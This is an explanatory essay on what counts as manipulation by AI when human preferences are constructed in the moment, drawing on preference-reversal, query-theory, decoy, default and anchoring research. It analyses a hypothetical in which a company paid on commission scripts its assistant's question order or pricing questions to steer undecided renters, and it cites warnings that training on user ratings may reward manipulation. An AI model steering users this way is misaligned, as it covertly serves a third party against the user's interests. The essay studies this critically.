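# What counts as manipulation by AI if human preferences are constructed in the moment

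## Manipulation, persuasion and the idea of a true preference

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people usually distinguish from both open argument and threats or force. They often describe it as leading someone away from what they really want. This description assumes that people want something definite before anyone tries to influence them, but behavioural scientists have been collecting evidence against that assumption for some sixty years. On many questions, people seem to work out what they want while they are answering, and how they are asked affects what they conclude. AI makes this a practical problem because an assistant that helps someone decide also chooses what to ask, in what order and in which words.

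### One tenant, two flats

Suppose Ruth has to choose between two flats at the same rent. One is small and ten minutes' walk from her office. The other has a second bedroom and a balcony but is fifty minutes away by train. She has seen both and likes them, and she asks an AI assistant to help her decide. The assistant first asks how many hours a week she is willing to lose to travelling. She adds up the hours and thinks about trains in January, and by the time the balcony comes up she is comparing everything with the small flat. She takes it. If the assistant had first asked where she would like to have breakfast on a Sunday, and later described the train journey as time to read, she would have taken the large one. In both cases the assistant tells her nothing false, and she signs the lease feeling that she got what she wanted.

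Renters already search in roughly this way. *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) describes chatbots that answer renters' questions and tools that narrow a search by their preferences. There is also good evidence that order alone can change a choice. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) biased people's choices between two equally attractive brands by changing which product information came first. The early information puts one brand in the lead, and people then interpret later information as more favorable to that brand than it is.

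In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, the same three researchers (Russo, Carlson and Meloy, 2006) used pairs of restaurants in which participants had rated one as worse. When the information came in a balanced order, 41% chose the worse one. Two weeks later the researchers gave the same people an order designed to favour it, and 62% chose it, with no loss of confidence and no useful awareness of what had happened. These participants did have an earlier rating that the new order led them away from, though it may not have been very firm, since 41% chose against it even when the order was balanced. Ruth, who likes both flats, is closer to the people choosing between equally attractive brands.

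Neither experiment involved a conversation. The closest to Ruth's case is an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), with 180 participants and six everyday decisions, including the choice of an apartment in Chicago. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made its recommendation, and half got the recommendation straight away. Those who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, against 46% in the other group. When a recommendation broke one of the stated requirements, the figures were 52% and 39%. They also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. The researchers put the two questions in random order and did not test one order or wording against another, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant could have steered Ruth towards either flat. It does suggest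 that people check an answer less carefully once an assistant has asked them what they want.

### The terms

A preference here is a ranking. Ruth prefers the small flat if, everything considered, she ranks it above the large one. A choice is what she does, and it can differ from her preference because people sometimes choose in haste, out of habit, or after misreading a form. A *true preference* is a ranking that Ruth has before anyone presents the options to her and that does not depend on how the options are presented. A *constructed preference* is one she forms while choosing or answering, partly from features of the situation, such as which question came first.

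Rational persuasion is influence by honest and relevant reasons that the person can weigh. The assistant rationally persuades Ruth if it points out that the last train leaves at eleven. Coercion changes a person's options, usually through a threat, as when the letting agent says he will keep Ruth's deposit unless she signs today. Manipulation is harder to define. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that it leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

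Ordinary usage is wider than that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) begins with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. They include exaggerating the merits of an option, guilt trips, and nagging, which nobody fails to notice.

Any theory of manipulation has to answer two questions, and confusing them causes trouble. The *identification question* is which influences are manipulative, and the *evaluation question* is what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would answer both at once, but it implies that an interrogator who justifiably plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find a hidden bomb is not manipulating anyone, which seems strange. Counting every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation,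 and then holding that manipulation is always wrong, condemns dressing up for a job interview. Philosophers have explained the wrong by the harm done, the loss of autonomy and the insult of handling a person like a device. All of these explanations presuppose some answer to the identification question, which constructed preferences make harder to answer.

### Goodin's test

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin influentially defined manipulation as power that someone exercises both deceptively and against the "putative will" of the people subject to it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, explains the putative will as the decision that the target would have made without the manipulation.

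Goodin understandably required more than deception for manipulation. Suppose Ruth has already decided on the small flat, and the agent falsely tells her that three other people are bidding for it. He has lied to her without changing her choice. Goodin described manipulation as "bending another's will", which requires that the person already wants something. Robert Dahl's classic 1957 definition of power also depends on what a person would have done anyway: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

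Critics have attacked both halves of the test. Noggle objects to requiring deception, since nagging and peer pressure involve none. He thinks the 1964 television advertisement that played on American voters' fear of nuclear war involved none either. Robert Wechsler, reviewing the book in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, had doubts about the putative will. He pointed out that "putative" basically means "assumed", and he could not see how an observer could assume what the public's will is, unless the people manipulated are somebody's political opponents.

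Wechsler worries about how to find out what people's will is, but Ruth's case raises a deeper problem. It is arguable whether the assistant deceived her. It said nothing false, but she has no idea that the order of its questions decided the matter, and Goodin wrote that manipulation in the strongest sense happens invisibly. The other half of the test is harder to apply, because it depends on what Ruth would have decided without the question about breakfast, and that depends on what the assistant would have asked instead. If it had asked about travelling time, she would have taken the small flat, and a third opening question might have led her back to the large one. Any conversation has to begin somewhere, and none of these openings is obviously the one without interference.

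A true preference would settle this. If Ruth had ranked the small flat higher all along, then the conversation that ended with the large flat led her away from what she preferred, and the other did not. The idea of a true preference is hard to give up because it lets a definition of manipulation distinguish between the two conversations.

### The argument from constructed preferences

Put together, these points yield a short argument:

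1. An influence is manipulative only if it leads a person away from what they truly prefer.
2. In many choices no such preference exists before the influence.
3. So in those choices nothing is manipulation.

The reasoning is valid, because nobody can lead Ruth away from a preference she does not have. Premise 1 is a tidied version of the everyday description of manipulation. Premise 2 rests mainly on experiments in which people rank A above B when asked one way and B above A when asked in an equivalent way.

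Researchers who build AI assistants have recently reached premise 2 in their own work. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from the psychological literature that asking people for their preferences influences how those preferences form. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or a technical explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study is small, and a request for help does not prove that the person had no preference beforehand, since someone who has always hated tight collars may need a picture only to learn what the shop calls them.

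The argument's conclusion is much harder to accept than its premises. Suppose that in Ruth's case the company that runs the assistant earns a commission on the large flat, and has found from thousands of earlier conversations that undecided tenants take the flat with the balcony more often if they hear about breakfast first. So it has the assistant open with breakfast. Most people would call that manipulation, whether or not Ruth had a settled ranking beforehand. The argument implies that it cannot be manipulation, because she was undecided. The same script could have counted as manipulation if she had arrived with a firm preference for the small flat and given way. Undecided people are presumably the easiest to steer, and a definition with this result protects them least.

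If the assistant lies about damp in the large flat, a defender of the argument can still call the lie manipulative. Ruth may have no ranking of the flats, but she surely prefers dry walls to wet ones, and the lie leads her away from what she prefers. Many ordinary frauds would still count as manipulation for the same reason. The defender cannot give this reply in the commission case, because Ruth cares about both her Sunday mornings and her travelling time, and the script affects only how much weight she gives each.

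The defender might also accept the conclusion but argue that it does no harm. Sophie Gibert, whose 2023 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Someone who agrees with her could say that the breakfast script is not manipulation and still condemn it as a breach of what an adviser owes a client. But giving up the word matters, because some laws and company rules use "manipulation" to define what they forbid.

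AI makes these concerns more pressing because an assistant can tailor each question and its phrasing to the person it is talking to. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system which has learnt a user's preferences could find the framings most likely to overcome that user's resistance, and could gradually shift the preferences themselves. Developers also adjust their models according to people's ratings of the answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may reward a model for manipulating its users.

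### Ways out

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject or repair a premise. Dropping premise 1 means judging whether an influence is manipulative by how it works, regardless of where the person ends up. One reason to consider this doesn't depend on preferences being constructed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He is leading her towards what she truly prefers, yet this still looks like manipulation, though perhaps justified. Goodin's test would count it as manipulation if Irving deceives her, because she would have gone back without his influence. Her putative will differs from her true preference here, and premise 1 depends only on her true preference. Philosophers disagree about what should replace premise 1. Some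 define manipulation as hidden influence, others as trickery or pressure, and each account has trouble with cases that another handles well.

A more conservative response is to keep premise 1 and redefine the *baseline*, the preference or choice against which to compare an influence. Even if Ruth had no ranking of the two flats, there may still be a fact about what she would choose with full information and no reasoning errors, what she would choose without the assistant, or which choice she would approve of after a winter of taking the train. Bengio and colleagues rely on this kind of baseline when they contrast what users want in the moment with what those users say they want given more time to reflect. Saracay and colleagues build one into their software, which simulates a shopper whose preferences take shape during a conversation. The shopper has a hidden target item from the start, and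 the conversation only adds to the features the shopper has an opinion about. They score an assistant by whether the shopper picks the target. Having a fixed target gives the benchmark a right answer, but it also assumes what premise 2 denies for people like Ruth.

The remaining option is to deny premise 2 and hold that people usually do have true preferences, which clumsy or slanted questions obscure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two extremes. They think that many of the judgements people give when rating AI answers reflect no genuine preference, but they reject the view that stated preferences never mean anything. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits with the person's related attitudes. Ruth's ranking of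 the flats changes with the wording because the example was set up that way, and it would take experiments to find out how many real choices do the same.

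## Preference reversals: asking differently changes the answer

The best-known experiments of this kind use gambles instead of flats. A gamble's odds and payoffs fit on one line, so a participant who ranks two gambles differently on two occasions is very unlikely to have learned anything new about them in between. Psychologists call such a switch a *preference reversal* if the two ways of asking are equivalent.

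Economists have traditionally assumed that this does not happen systematically. They rely on *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference should give the same ranking. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic compares this to weighing two objects. A pan balance shows which one is heavier, while a sliding scale gives a separate reading for each, and the two methods agree. Choosing between two gambles is like using the pan balance, and pricing each one is like using the scale.

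### The casino bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, compared the two methods on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Players bought 250 chips with their own money, usually at 5 cents each. One pair of bets looked like this:

- The P bet (P for probability) gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
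- The dollar bet gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both are worth 9 chips on average:

P bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 108 / 12 = 9

Dollar bet: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 108 / 12 = 9

Even though the two bets have the same average payoff, a cautious player can sensibly prefer the P bet, and someone who enjoys a long shot can prefer the other. Procedure invariance requires only that each person rank the same bet higher under both methods.

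Players first chose between the bets in each pair. Later the dealer presented the bets one at a time, told the player that she owned each one, and asked for the smallest number of chips she would sell it for. A spin of the wheel then produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she had to play it. Under these rules, a player gained nothing by exaggerating her price. If she would have been content with 9 chips but asked for 12, an offer of 11 would leave her playing the bet when she would rather have sold it.

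According to Slovic, players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the dollar bet. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic found this reversal in 81% of cases where a player chose the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the dollar bet and pricing the P bet higher, happened in only 10% of the cases where it could have, although carelessness alone should have produced many reversals of both kinds.

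The players were not all novices either. The 44 people who finished the game included seven Las Vegas dealers, a mathematician and an Air Force pilot. They were persistent, though, since a game took one to four hours and players completed only 53 of the 86 games they started.

The game also included unfavourable bets, which were mirror images of the favourable ones. Players offered too much to escape the ones with a large possible loss, including ones they had earlier chosen over the alternative. Reversals in the predicted direction occurred in 76% of those cases. This is evidence against the idea that players overpriced the long shots because they wanted to keep them and enjoy the spin, since a player who wanted more action would have offered too little to get rid of the unfavourable bets.

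### How a reversal can cost money

Suppose a player chooses the P bet over the dollar bet but prices the dollar bet at 12 chips and the P bet at 9. A trader who knows this can make three deals with her:

1. She pays 12 chips for the dollar bet, which is what she thinks it is worth.
2. She swaps it for the P bet, which she prefers.
3. She sells the P bet for 9 chips, her own price for it.

She now has no bet and 3 chips fewer than she started with, even though nobody has spun the wheel. If she hesitates to trade at exactly her own prices, the trader can charge her 11 for the dollar bet and pay her 10 for the P bet. Then every deal looks like an improvement to her, but she still loses a chip each time they repeat the cycle. Economists call such a person a money pump.

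The example assumes that her prices hold for both buying and selling, but the casino players gave only selling prices. People generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe a large body of evidence that this gap is wider than standard theory can explain. If the player would sell the dollar bet for 12 chips but pay only 8 for it, the same three deals leave her one chip richer. So a reversal between choices and selling prices does not necessarily make someone exploitable. But Slovic reports that he and Lichtenstein turned some persistent participants in their first experiments into money pumps, who kept handing over money without ever playing the gambles.

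### The economists' attempt to get rid of it

If people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, economists cannot infer a single ranking from both answers. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they drew up thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, one of which was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. Grether and Plott raised the incentives, controlled for task order and changes in income, let participants say they were indifferent, tested whether they were treating the price question as bargaining, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.

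Other economists tried harder to eliminate the reversals. One team increased the face value of the payoffs. Robert Reilly placed the money at stake on a desk in front of the participant and increased the potential losses, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat but left a substantial number. Because neither attempt eliminated the reversals, it is difficult to dismiss the casino result as the product of boredom or small stakes.

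### Circular preferences or conflicting methods

A reversal can happen in two ways, and only the second violates procedure invariance. In the first, the player reports her preferences accurately every time, but they are *intransitive*, meaning they run in a circle: she prefers the dollar bet to 10 chips, 10 chips to the P bet, and the P bet to the dollar bet. In the second, her preferences follow a consistent order when she chooses, but asking her for prices produces a different order.

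Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a sure amount of money that lay between a person's two prices. With prices of 12 and 9 chips, the sure amount might be 10. The person then chooses between each bet and the 10 chips. Since she has already chosen the P bet over the dollar bet, there are four possibilities:

| Dollar bet or 10 chips? | P bet or 10 chips? | Diagnosis |
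|---|---|---|
| Dollar bet | 10 chips | Her choices run in a circle |
| 10 chips | 10 chips | She overpriced the dollar bet |
| Dollar bet | P bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| 10 chips | P bet | She did both |

In the second row, for instance, she said she wouldn't sell the dollar bet for less than 12 chips, but when offered a choice between the bet and 10 chips, she takes the chips. Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals. Only about 10% of these were intransitive, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing the dollar bet alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the choice, which doesn't imply that the choice was right and the price was wrong.

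The split matters for premise 2, the claim that in many choices people have no true preference before someone influences them. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A has no ranking for any method to discover. But if a person's choices and prices each give a consistent ranking and the two rankings differ, one of them might still be the true one.

*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) gives a reason for caution about the 10% figure. A person may have circular preferences only over a narrow range of sure amounts, so an experimenter who tests one or a few fixed amounts can easily miss them. The paper's own experiments used many sure amounts and still broadly support the 1990 diagnosis.

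### Why choosing and pricing disagree

The leading explanation for overpricing is *scale compatibility*, the tendency to give a feature more weight when it comes in the same units as the answer. The price and the prize are both amounts of money, so someone pricing the dollar bet starts from the 79-chip prize and adjusts downwards for the poor odds, but usually not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets doesn't have to produce a number and pays more attention to the chance of winning.

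This explanation implies that reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. In an experiment that Slovic describes, they fell from 41% of cases to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. The explanation also implies that reversals can occur without risk. Tversky and his colleagues offered people a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and 74% took the earlier payment. But when they had to name the immediate cash sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75% put a higher value on the later one.

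A second explanation is the *prominence effect*. When people choose between options, they tend to pick the one that is better on the most important feature, partly because this is easy to justify to themselves and others. When they instead have to fill in a number that makes two options equally good, they must work out how much of one feature they would give up for another.

The standard illustration is a problem about two road safety programmes. Programme X saves more lives than Programme Y but costs more for each life saved. When respondents had to choose, 67% chose X. Other respondents saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and had to supply a figure that made the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference between the programmes. For example, someone who thinks X would be exactly as good as Y at a cost of $40 million should choose Y, because X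 actually costs $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for X. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, nearly everyone who would have chosen X in the first version would have implied a preference for Y in the second.

Similar conflicts occur with ordinary goods. In one experiment in Slovic's review, participants tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to price the computer higher, and 41% of them reversed in this way. In *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, researchers offered participants either two macarons now or three in a week. Among those who chose between the offers, 43% wanted the three. Among those who said what they would pay for each, 76% priced the three higher, excluding people who gave both the same price. When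 both offers were about a year away, 88% favoured the three under either method. The researchers think that asking for a price makes people consider what similar things cost elsewhere and give less attention to features such as the delay. Choosing and pricing can therefore agree, depending on what is on offer.

### Markets that remove reversals

Some experimenters eventually eliminated reversals. Chu and Chu (1990), whose work Loomes and colleagues review, made participants with inconsistent answers go through cycles of losing trades like the one above. Participants quickly stopped giving exploitable answers and applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. In later experiments by other researchers, the lesson also carried over to hypothetical gambles for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear.

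Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, obtained a similar result without exploiting anyone. They had participants price the bets in a repeated auction. Reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth round, most people's bids were consistent with their choices, and reversals in the predicted direction were no longer more common than the opposite kind.

The auction could make reversals rarer simply because people copy each other's prices, even if experience doesn't reveal what they wanted all along. Each seller names a minimum price, and the one with the lowest price sells at the second-lowest. With more than three sellers, the market price is therefore lower than what the typical seller asked for. Participants may then move their own prices towards the market price even though it contains no information about what a bet should be worth to them, which Loomes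 and colleagues call *shaping*. This lowers asking prices, and can lower them more for the dollar bet because a large prize leaves more room for different valuations. Cox and Grether's participants did adjust their prices towards those they had seen.

Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to control for shaping. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become less common. They also doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from the money-pump experiments, because people rarely lose money within minutes of giving an inconsistent answer unless they are being conned. Their point applies even more strongly to someone like Ruth, who might sign a lease once every several years and never learn what the other flat would have been like.

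### Random variation

People also give different answers when someone asks them exactly the same question twice. Loomes and Pogrebna show how this can imitate circular preferences. They imagine 100 people who, on average, value a P bet and a dollar bet equally, and who pick each half the time when choosing between them. Offered a sure sum somewhat above that value, these people choose it over the P bet with a probability of 0.93 but still choose the dollar bet over it with a probability of 0.27. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of a circle that matches the usual reversal:

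0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.126

The chance of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73 ≈ 0.026. So an experimenter would expect twelve or thirteen people to make circular choices in the usual direction and only two or three in the other, although nobody's underlying preferences are circular.

To account for random variation, the researchers asked 101 people to make the same choices repeatedly. The dollar bet was now a 30% chance of £40 and the P bet a 70% chance of £15. Each bet came up four times against every whole-pound amount from £4 to £12, which let the researchers infer what it was worth to each person without asking for a price. These inferred values mostly agreed with the person's direct choices between the bets, and only 10 of the 101 participants showed a strict reversal in either direction. But when the researchers asked directly for prices, the same people who had chosen consistently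 showed the usual reversals strongly. Random variation explains much of the apparent circularity, but it doesn't explain the conflict between choosing and pricing.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, give noise a larger role. They gave people cash and asked what chance of winning would persuade them to exchange it for a bet, so people answered with a probability instead of a price. Reversals became less frequent, and a model of random choice could account for those that remained. People who made more errors by other measures sometimes had fewer reversals. A procedure can evidently produce answers that better match people's choices without making anyone more rational, which is another reason not to assume that it has found a true preference when reversals disappear.

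### Is there a ranking underneath?

Slovic begins his review with a joke, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research on preferences supports the third umpire. But in the casino paper about two decades earlier, he and Lichtenstein had written that the strain of combining different kinds of information leads a person to judgements that do "an injustice to his underlying system of values", which assumes that those values already exist. The casino results are compatible with both views, and it took a much larger body of research on framing and choice to change Slovic's mind.

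A reversal shows that choices and prices can't both accurately reflect one stable ranking, but it doesn't show whether either does. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants made orderly repeated choices, but their prices were regular too. Someone who believes in true preferences therefore can't argue from regularity alone that choosing reveals the preference and pricing distorts it. Deciding which method to trust also requires some idea of what counts as a mistake.

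The experiments also suggest that people do have some preferences. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants chose the P bet over £4 for sure 92% of the time, but over £12 only 13% of the time. Reversals occur when each option is better in one respect and neither is clearly better overall. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs this way, so the 87% figure doesn't estimate how often people reverse their preferences in daily life. It does support premise 2 for choices of this kind, because nobody has yet found a ranking of the options that stays the same however the question is asked.

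### Choosing the question

For such choices, whoever decides whether to ask "which do you want?" or "what is it worth to you?" can determine the ranking. Smaller changes to the question can also change the answer. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020) gave people choices between gambles and sure amounts. Changing only the spacing of the sure amounts reversed some of the participants' preferences about risk.

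Suppose Ruth's assistant asks which flat she wants. If she cares most about the journey to work, she will probably choose the small one near the office. If the assistant instead asks how much rent she would be willing to pay for each, she may think about what flats cost and name a higher figure for the large one, because she knows a second bedroom costs extra. This prediction is extrapolated from bets and macarons, and it could fail, because living near the office also raises the rent. But if it holds, a company that earns a commission on the large flat can steer her towards it without a script about Sunday breakfast. Its assistant can ask what each flat is worth to her, recommend the one with the higher figure, and truthfully tell her that it went by her own answers.

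## How far human preferences are constructed

Researchers who describe preferences as constructed can mean three different things:

- *The weak claim:* people have complete preferences but report them with errors.
- *The moderate claim:* people have partial preferences, which settle some comparisons, and features of the situation settle the rest.
- *The strong claim:* on some matters, people have no preference at all until someone puts the question to them.

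Slovic borrowed a joke from Tversky and Thaler (1990) in which three umpires stand for different views about values. One says he calls pitches as he sees them. He represents the weak claim, that values are like body temperature, which exists whether or not anyone reads it correctly. Another says he calls them as they are. He thinks people know their values as they know the multiplication table, so he would reject the weak, moderate and strong claims. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, which is the strong claim. No umpire in the joke represents the moderate claim, but one could say that a pitch down the middle is a strike whoever is umpiring, while a pitch on the edge of the zone is whatever the umpire calls it.

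If only the weak claim is true, Ruth had a ranking of the two flats all along and the assistant's questions made her misread it, so premise 2 is false. If the strong claim is true of flats, she had no ranking. If the moderate claim is true, whether she had one depends on how close in value the two flats are to her.

### Mugs and snacks

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses two experiments that make the weak claim hard to maintain as a complete account. In one, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices. Other students got no mug but chose between a mug and each of the same amounts of money. Both groups could therefore leave with either a mug or the same amount of cash. Sellers valued the mug at a median of $7.12, and choosers at $3.12.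 The usual explanation is that sellers think about losing a mug, choosers think about gaining one, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

Noise alone can't explain such a large gap in one direction. Someone who holds the weak claim has to say that at least one way of asking is biased, but as Infante and colleagues point out, the result doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. It also doesn't suggest that the students had no preferences about mugs. Presumably nobody in either group would have turned down $100 for one. But at $5, the typical seller would keep the mug and the typical chooser would take the money.

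In the other experiment, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered workers a free snack that would arrive a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The researchers separately varied the time of day the snack would arrive. For the same delivery time, people who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple. Their hunger while choosing did not indicate how hungry they would be in a week. Unfamiliarity can't explain the result either, since office workers know what apples and Mars bars taste like.

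### How the order of reasons can decide

Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) developed to explain the gap between buying and selling prices, describes how a situation could have this much influence:

1. A person who has to value something asks herself questions, such as why she would want it and why she might not.
2. She takes the questions one at a time, and the situation affects which comes first. A seller tends to start with reasons to keep the mug, and a buyer with reasons to do without it.
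3. The first question brings more reasons to mind than the second. This is partly because her attention is limited, and partly because the reasons she has already thought of make opposing ones harder to recall.
4. She sets a value that reflects the reasons she has come up with.

To test the theory, researchers ask people to list their thoughts while they decide. They then score the order from 1, if every thought in favour of the item came before every thought against it, to −1 for the reverse. Sellers scored 0.62 on average and buyers 0.26. The buyers' positive score means that they too tended to list the advantages first, contrary to the simplest version of the theory, though they reached the drawbacks sooner than sellers did. Experiments that changed the order directly provide better evidence. When researchers told people to begin with the question they would normally consider second, the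 gap between buyers and sellers shrank or disappeared.

Ruth's assistant asks such questions out loud and sets their order, which she would otherwise have set herself. If it starts with Sunday breakfast, she may think of five good things about a balcony before she thinks about trains, and then find only two objections to them. This extrapolates from prices to conversations, but it would explain how her choice can change without new information.

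Query theory fits the moderate claim better than the strong one. Ruth's dislike of trains in January and her fondness for long breakfasts were in her memory before anyone asked. The conversation affects how many reasons of each kind she has in mind when she decides.

### A third flat

Suppose the assistant adds a third flat to the list, at the same rent. It has a second bedroom but no balcony, and it is an hour from the office. It is worse than the large flat wherever the two differ, but it has more space than the small flat. Psychologists call such an option a decoy. Ruth has no reason to take it, and its presence shouldn't affect how she ranks the other two. But people more often choose the option a decoy resembles when the decoy is present, which is called the *decoy effect*, or attraction effect.

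Wikipedia's *Decoy effect* recounts a popular demonstration by the psychologist Dan Ariely, who asked students to choose a magazine subscription. They could have the website alone, the printed magazine alone, or both for the same price as the printed magazine. No one chose the printed magazine alone. When Ariely removed that option, 68% chose the website and 32% chose both, roughly the reverse of the split when it was offered.

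Later studies of the attraction effect have had mixed results. Marini and Paglieri (2025), in *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces*, found that it still occurs when people choose among many options. Two decoys worked better than one, but adding more undermined the effect, and decoys couldn't promote an option in the middle of the range. According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), the effect is large when the options are described in numbers, but recent research has raised doubts about how far it extends. Huber and colleagues, who discovered it, responded to earlier failures to find the effect by setting out conditions for a fair test, including that people must not already have a strong preference between the main options. Trendl and colleagues (2021) then met those conditions in a test with films as the options and found an effect of zero.

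The size of a context effect also depends on how it is measured. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, distinguishes an option's share of all choices from its share relative to one competitor. Suppose 100 people split evenly between Ruth's two flats, and a third flat then draws ten of them away from the small one. The large flat's share among people still choosing between the original two rises from 50% to 56%, although the same 50 people choose it. The meta-analysis found reliable shifts in relative shares, but decoys had only a weak effect on the share of all choices, which is the measure that matters to a company that wants more people to rent the large flat.

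Decoys and other context effects also weaken when people state prices instead of choosing. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports this across 22 studies, as long as the options have some feature, such as floor area, that predicts what similar things cost. So asking Ruth what each flat is worth to her would make a decoy less effective. She is probably most vulnerable to decoys when she compares rows of figures on a screen, and less vulnerable after she has visited the flats.

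### Boxes already ticked

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people ending up with an option. Most of the studies found an effect in the expected direction, but several found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to end up with an option when it was the default.

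Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without removing options or making them much more expensive or difficult to choose. Researchers have argued for years about how well nudges work on average. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the latest contribution, puts the chance that hundreds of different nudges all have the same effect at "nil", and treats any average as at best the centre of a wide range of effects.

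The dispute began when a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues reported that nudges had an average effect of d = 0.43. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, argued that this was too high, probably because studies with small or negative results had gone unpublished. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* describes a correction by Maier and colleagues that left no evidence of an overall effect. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering about 30 million people, in which the average also became indistinguishable from zero after correction. But Maier and colleagues noted that results varied so much that some nudges may well work. The research-methods blog Data Colada calls both the original and the corrected averages meaningless because they combine results that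 have no common measure.

The default studies at least concern a single technique, and there is little doubt that defaults often work, but it is less clear what this implies about preferences. Suppose Ruth's rental application has the box for a parking space already ticked. She might leave it ticked because she is in a hurry, or because she assumes that most tenants need a space. In the first case she may already have a preference that she hasn't acted on, and in the second she has treated the tick as advice. The default has helped to construct her preference only if she wants the space more because it already seems to be hers. Defaults can therefore change many choices while providing only weak evidence for the moderate or strong claim.

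### Prices from nowhere

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found perhaps the most striking evidence for the strong claim. They asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then state the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16.

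Almost all the students also ranked the products the same way, valuing the keyboard more than a cordless trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because a random number can influence the first price, and people then keep their other prices in line with it. Even taken at face value, the experiment supports the strong claim for how much people will pay but not for how they rank the products.

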